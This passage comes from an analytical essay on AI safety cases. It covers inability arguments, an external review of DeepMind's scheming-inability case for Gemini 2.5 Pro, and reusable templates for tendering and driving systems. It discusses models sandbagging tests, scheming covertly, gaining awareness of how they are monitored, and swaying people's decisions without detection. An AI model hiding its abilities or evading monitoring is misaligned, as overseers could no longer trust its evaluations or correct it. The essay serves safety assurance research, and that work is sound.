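Goemans and colleagues chose the inability argument because it was the simplest and best understood, and developers largely relied on it in 2024. Models have since become far more capable, and it is no longer credible that the strongest models of 2026 give a non-expert no substantial help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The template's reasoning is still valid, but properly conducted tests of such a model would contradict the third statement.

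Rising capability also weakens the second statement, since a more capable model may be better at recognising a test and hiding what it can do. The confirmation measure from the MC/DC example shows the effect. Suppose an incapable model scores below the threshold 95% of the time and a capable model does so 5% of the time. A low score is then 19 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one. If the capable model hides its ability in half of all tests, the ratio drops to about 1.8, so the same low score is only weak evidence that a model is incapable. Mistakes about this also matter more as capability rises.

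A developer could keep the template and choose a higher level, for example by claiming that the model gives no substantial help to professional hackers. That would require harder tasks and expert volunteers, and the claim would hold only until the next improvement. Otherwise the developer needs another argument. Goemans and colleagues mention control arguments, in which safeguards prevent the harm, and trustworthiness arguments, in which the model could do harm but consistently behaves well. A control argument needs guards of some kind, so it has the same difficulty with open-ended language as Bloomfield and Rushby's approach.

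### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

The most detailed public test of an inability argument concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Let H mean that a misaligned model could cause severe harm, S that it has the stealth of the most skilled humans, and A that it has basic situational awareness, such as knowing how people monitor it. The core of the case is:

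- H ⊃ (S ∧ A): severe harm requires both abilities.
- ¬S ∨ ¬A: the model lacks at least one of them.
- Therefore ¬H.

Expert literature and an analysis of threats support the first premise, and tests on proxy tasks support the second.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months examining the safety case with Assurance 2.0. They first read it separately and wrote down their doubts. They then worked through its scope, logic, underlying theory and evidence before building arguments against it. They had little contact with DeepMind.

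Some of the gaps the reviewers found are failures of instantiation. The top claim in DeepMind's diagram still refers to "model X" and "deployment Y". The text specifies an internal deployment, but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The diagram covers every kind of severe harm, but the argument is about scheming. The reviewers also could not tell what the "model" included. They described a deployed system as having eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests mainly concerned one of these components, the language model itself.

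The first premise is a theory, although DeepMind did not present it as one. The reviewers labelled it Theory 1 and looked for counterexamples. It rested partly on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Two incidents that required no exceptional stealth count against that claim. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows computers and caused billions of dollars in losses. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

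The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The reviewers set their own threshold because DeepMind had not defined severe harm. DeepMind could reply that both events were accidents, not scheming. But if an accidental fault can pass through a company's ordinary checks, a deliberate one that looks like an accident might too.

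The reviewers also object to the "or" in the second premise and recommend showing that the model lacks both abilities. The argument is valid with the "or", so this objection is another doubt about Theory 1. If either ability alone could be enough to cause severe harm, the first premise becomes H ⊃ (S ∨ A), and ruling out H then requires ¬S ∧ ¬A. Even that may not be enough, because a user's prompt could give the model the information it lacks about its situation.

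Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers considered only two of the five stealth tests informative. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

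They then wrote three counter-cases, which argue that the safety case does not establish its conclusion, without trying to show that harm will occur:

- The tests cannot rule out sandbagging, and they observe behaviour on particular tasks while the claim is about the absence of an ability.
- Human oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of employees, because a model works faster and can produce more than people can check. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.
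- Tests of the product are not enough without evidence about the organisation, for instance that it deploys the version it tested and that somebody has the authority to stop a release.

The review applied the standards for a deployment decision, but the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or meant it as research. The original case follows no specific method, as Bloomfield and Rushby note on their Assurance 2.0 website, so its departures from the rules of CAE matter less than the weakness of Theory 1. Bloomfield also helped to design the review, so it was not a fully independent trial of his method. The reviewers had already raised many of the concerns in their first, unstructured reading, although they had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before.

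The clearest lesson for reusable arguments is to write the theory as a separate document. DeepMind's case cited no established theory, so the reviewers could not check whether DeepMind had applied one correctly, and they had to extract Theory 1 from the argument themselves. If Theory 1 had been a separate document, specialists could have tested it against the CrowdStrike example before anyone used it to defend a model. The reviewers' list of defeaters could now become the standing defeaters in a template for the next case of this kind.

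Such a template also needs an expiry condition. DeepMind's case was meant to cover immediate successors of the model for four months, but this limit did not depend on any measurement. Developers try to improve planning and awareness of context to make their products more useful, and each improvement brings the model closer to abilities that the case assumes it lacks. A precondition could require new tests whenever the model, its tools or its memory changes.

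### A catalogue and two driving patterns

Two publications from 2026 offer reusable arguments for a wider range of AI systems. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, classify the parts of a safety case into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence, which can overlap. Their templates show how to arrange these parts, and their four patterns are smaller pieces for recurring problems: abilities that developers discover only after training, comparison with an existing system when there is no agreed right answer, frequent updates, and decisions about whether a risk is below a threshold.

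One case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Nobody can look up the correct winner of a tender, so a natural claim is that the system is no worse than the officials who did the work before. Suppose both make mistakes on 5% of tenders, but the officials' mistakes are random while the system's all exclude small firms. The system could then drive small firms out of public contracts, even though its error rate is no higher. A theory of comparison would have to specify which differences matter and how to measure them.

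The catalogue can remind an author to ask for a baseline, but it classifies arguments without explaining why any of them works, and in that respect it is a layout. Lee and colleagues do identify a precondition that is easy to miss, which is that the tested version of the language model is still in use. Many applications use a model from another company, which may change the model without notice, so the application's owner cannot assume that this precondition holds.

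*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) has a much narrower scope. It presents two GSN patterns for cars driven by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions. One pattern argues that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as a passenger telling it to reverse when someone is standing behind it. The other argues that the car accepts safe instructions. Both patterns divide the claim by driving situation. The paper also extends a standard hazard analysis to include "safe events", which record what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

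Yu and colleagues used the patterns in a safety case for SimLingo, a VLA driving system that runs in the CARLA simulator. Their analysis lists nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and being at an intersection. As in domain decomposition, this division is sound only if the situations cover all the driving that the claim is about. Even within one situation, the instruction "speed up" may be safe on an empty road and dangerous near a school. Yu and colleagues recognise that safety depends heavily on context and conclude that instructions must be explicitly labelled safe or dangerous. A theory would have to explain how to assign the labels correctly and why a model that rejects the dangerous instructions in a test will reject others on the road.

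The patterns do not yet come with such a theory. The team developed them largely from SimLingo, with some scenarios from other systems, and then demonstrated them on SimLingo, so the case study is a weak test of whether they suit other cars. The published procedure also includes a search for suitable evidence for every lowest-level goal, but has no step for when there is none. The team plans further case studies and patterns for ambiguous or hostile instructions.

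### Where tested theories might come from

Some existing theories can already support parts of an AI case. The theory of guards is the most mature where the safe condition is simple, as with the aircraft and its permitted area. Statistical testing is another candidate because it treats software as a black box, so it doesn't matter that nobody understands the weights. Bloomfield and Rushby think such testing might support a failure probability of about one in a thousand, though they stress that the testing is demanding. A network that reads the same gauges in the same plant every day might meet the preconditions for statistical testing.

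A public chatbot would not, because its users can choose inputs to make it fail. If one prompt in a million got past its safeguards, random testing would probably miss it, but an attacker who found it could use it every time and share it. The test profile would then be almost unrelated to real use.

The inability argument needs two new theories, one for each of its preconditions. Researchers can test a theory of elicitation by training a model to hide a known ability and checking whether their methods recover it. A theory of proxy tasks is harder to test. Evaluators could write down what each score implies about real attacks before a model's release, then compare these predictions with what people do with the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest a smaller version of this, in which evaluators forecast how test results will carry over to new conditions.

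Both kinds of test produce evidence about particular models, and a method that exposes hidden abilities in one generation may fail on the next. This affects how much time reuse saves. In the earlier example, a theory took 30 days to review, and it took ten uses to save that much time. If every new generation of models requires another 30-day review, the theory must be used ten times per generation to make up for the time spent reviewing it.
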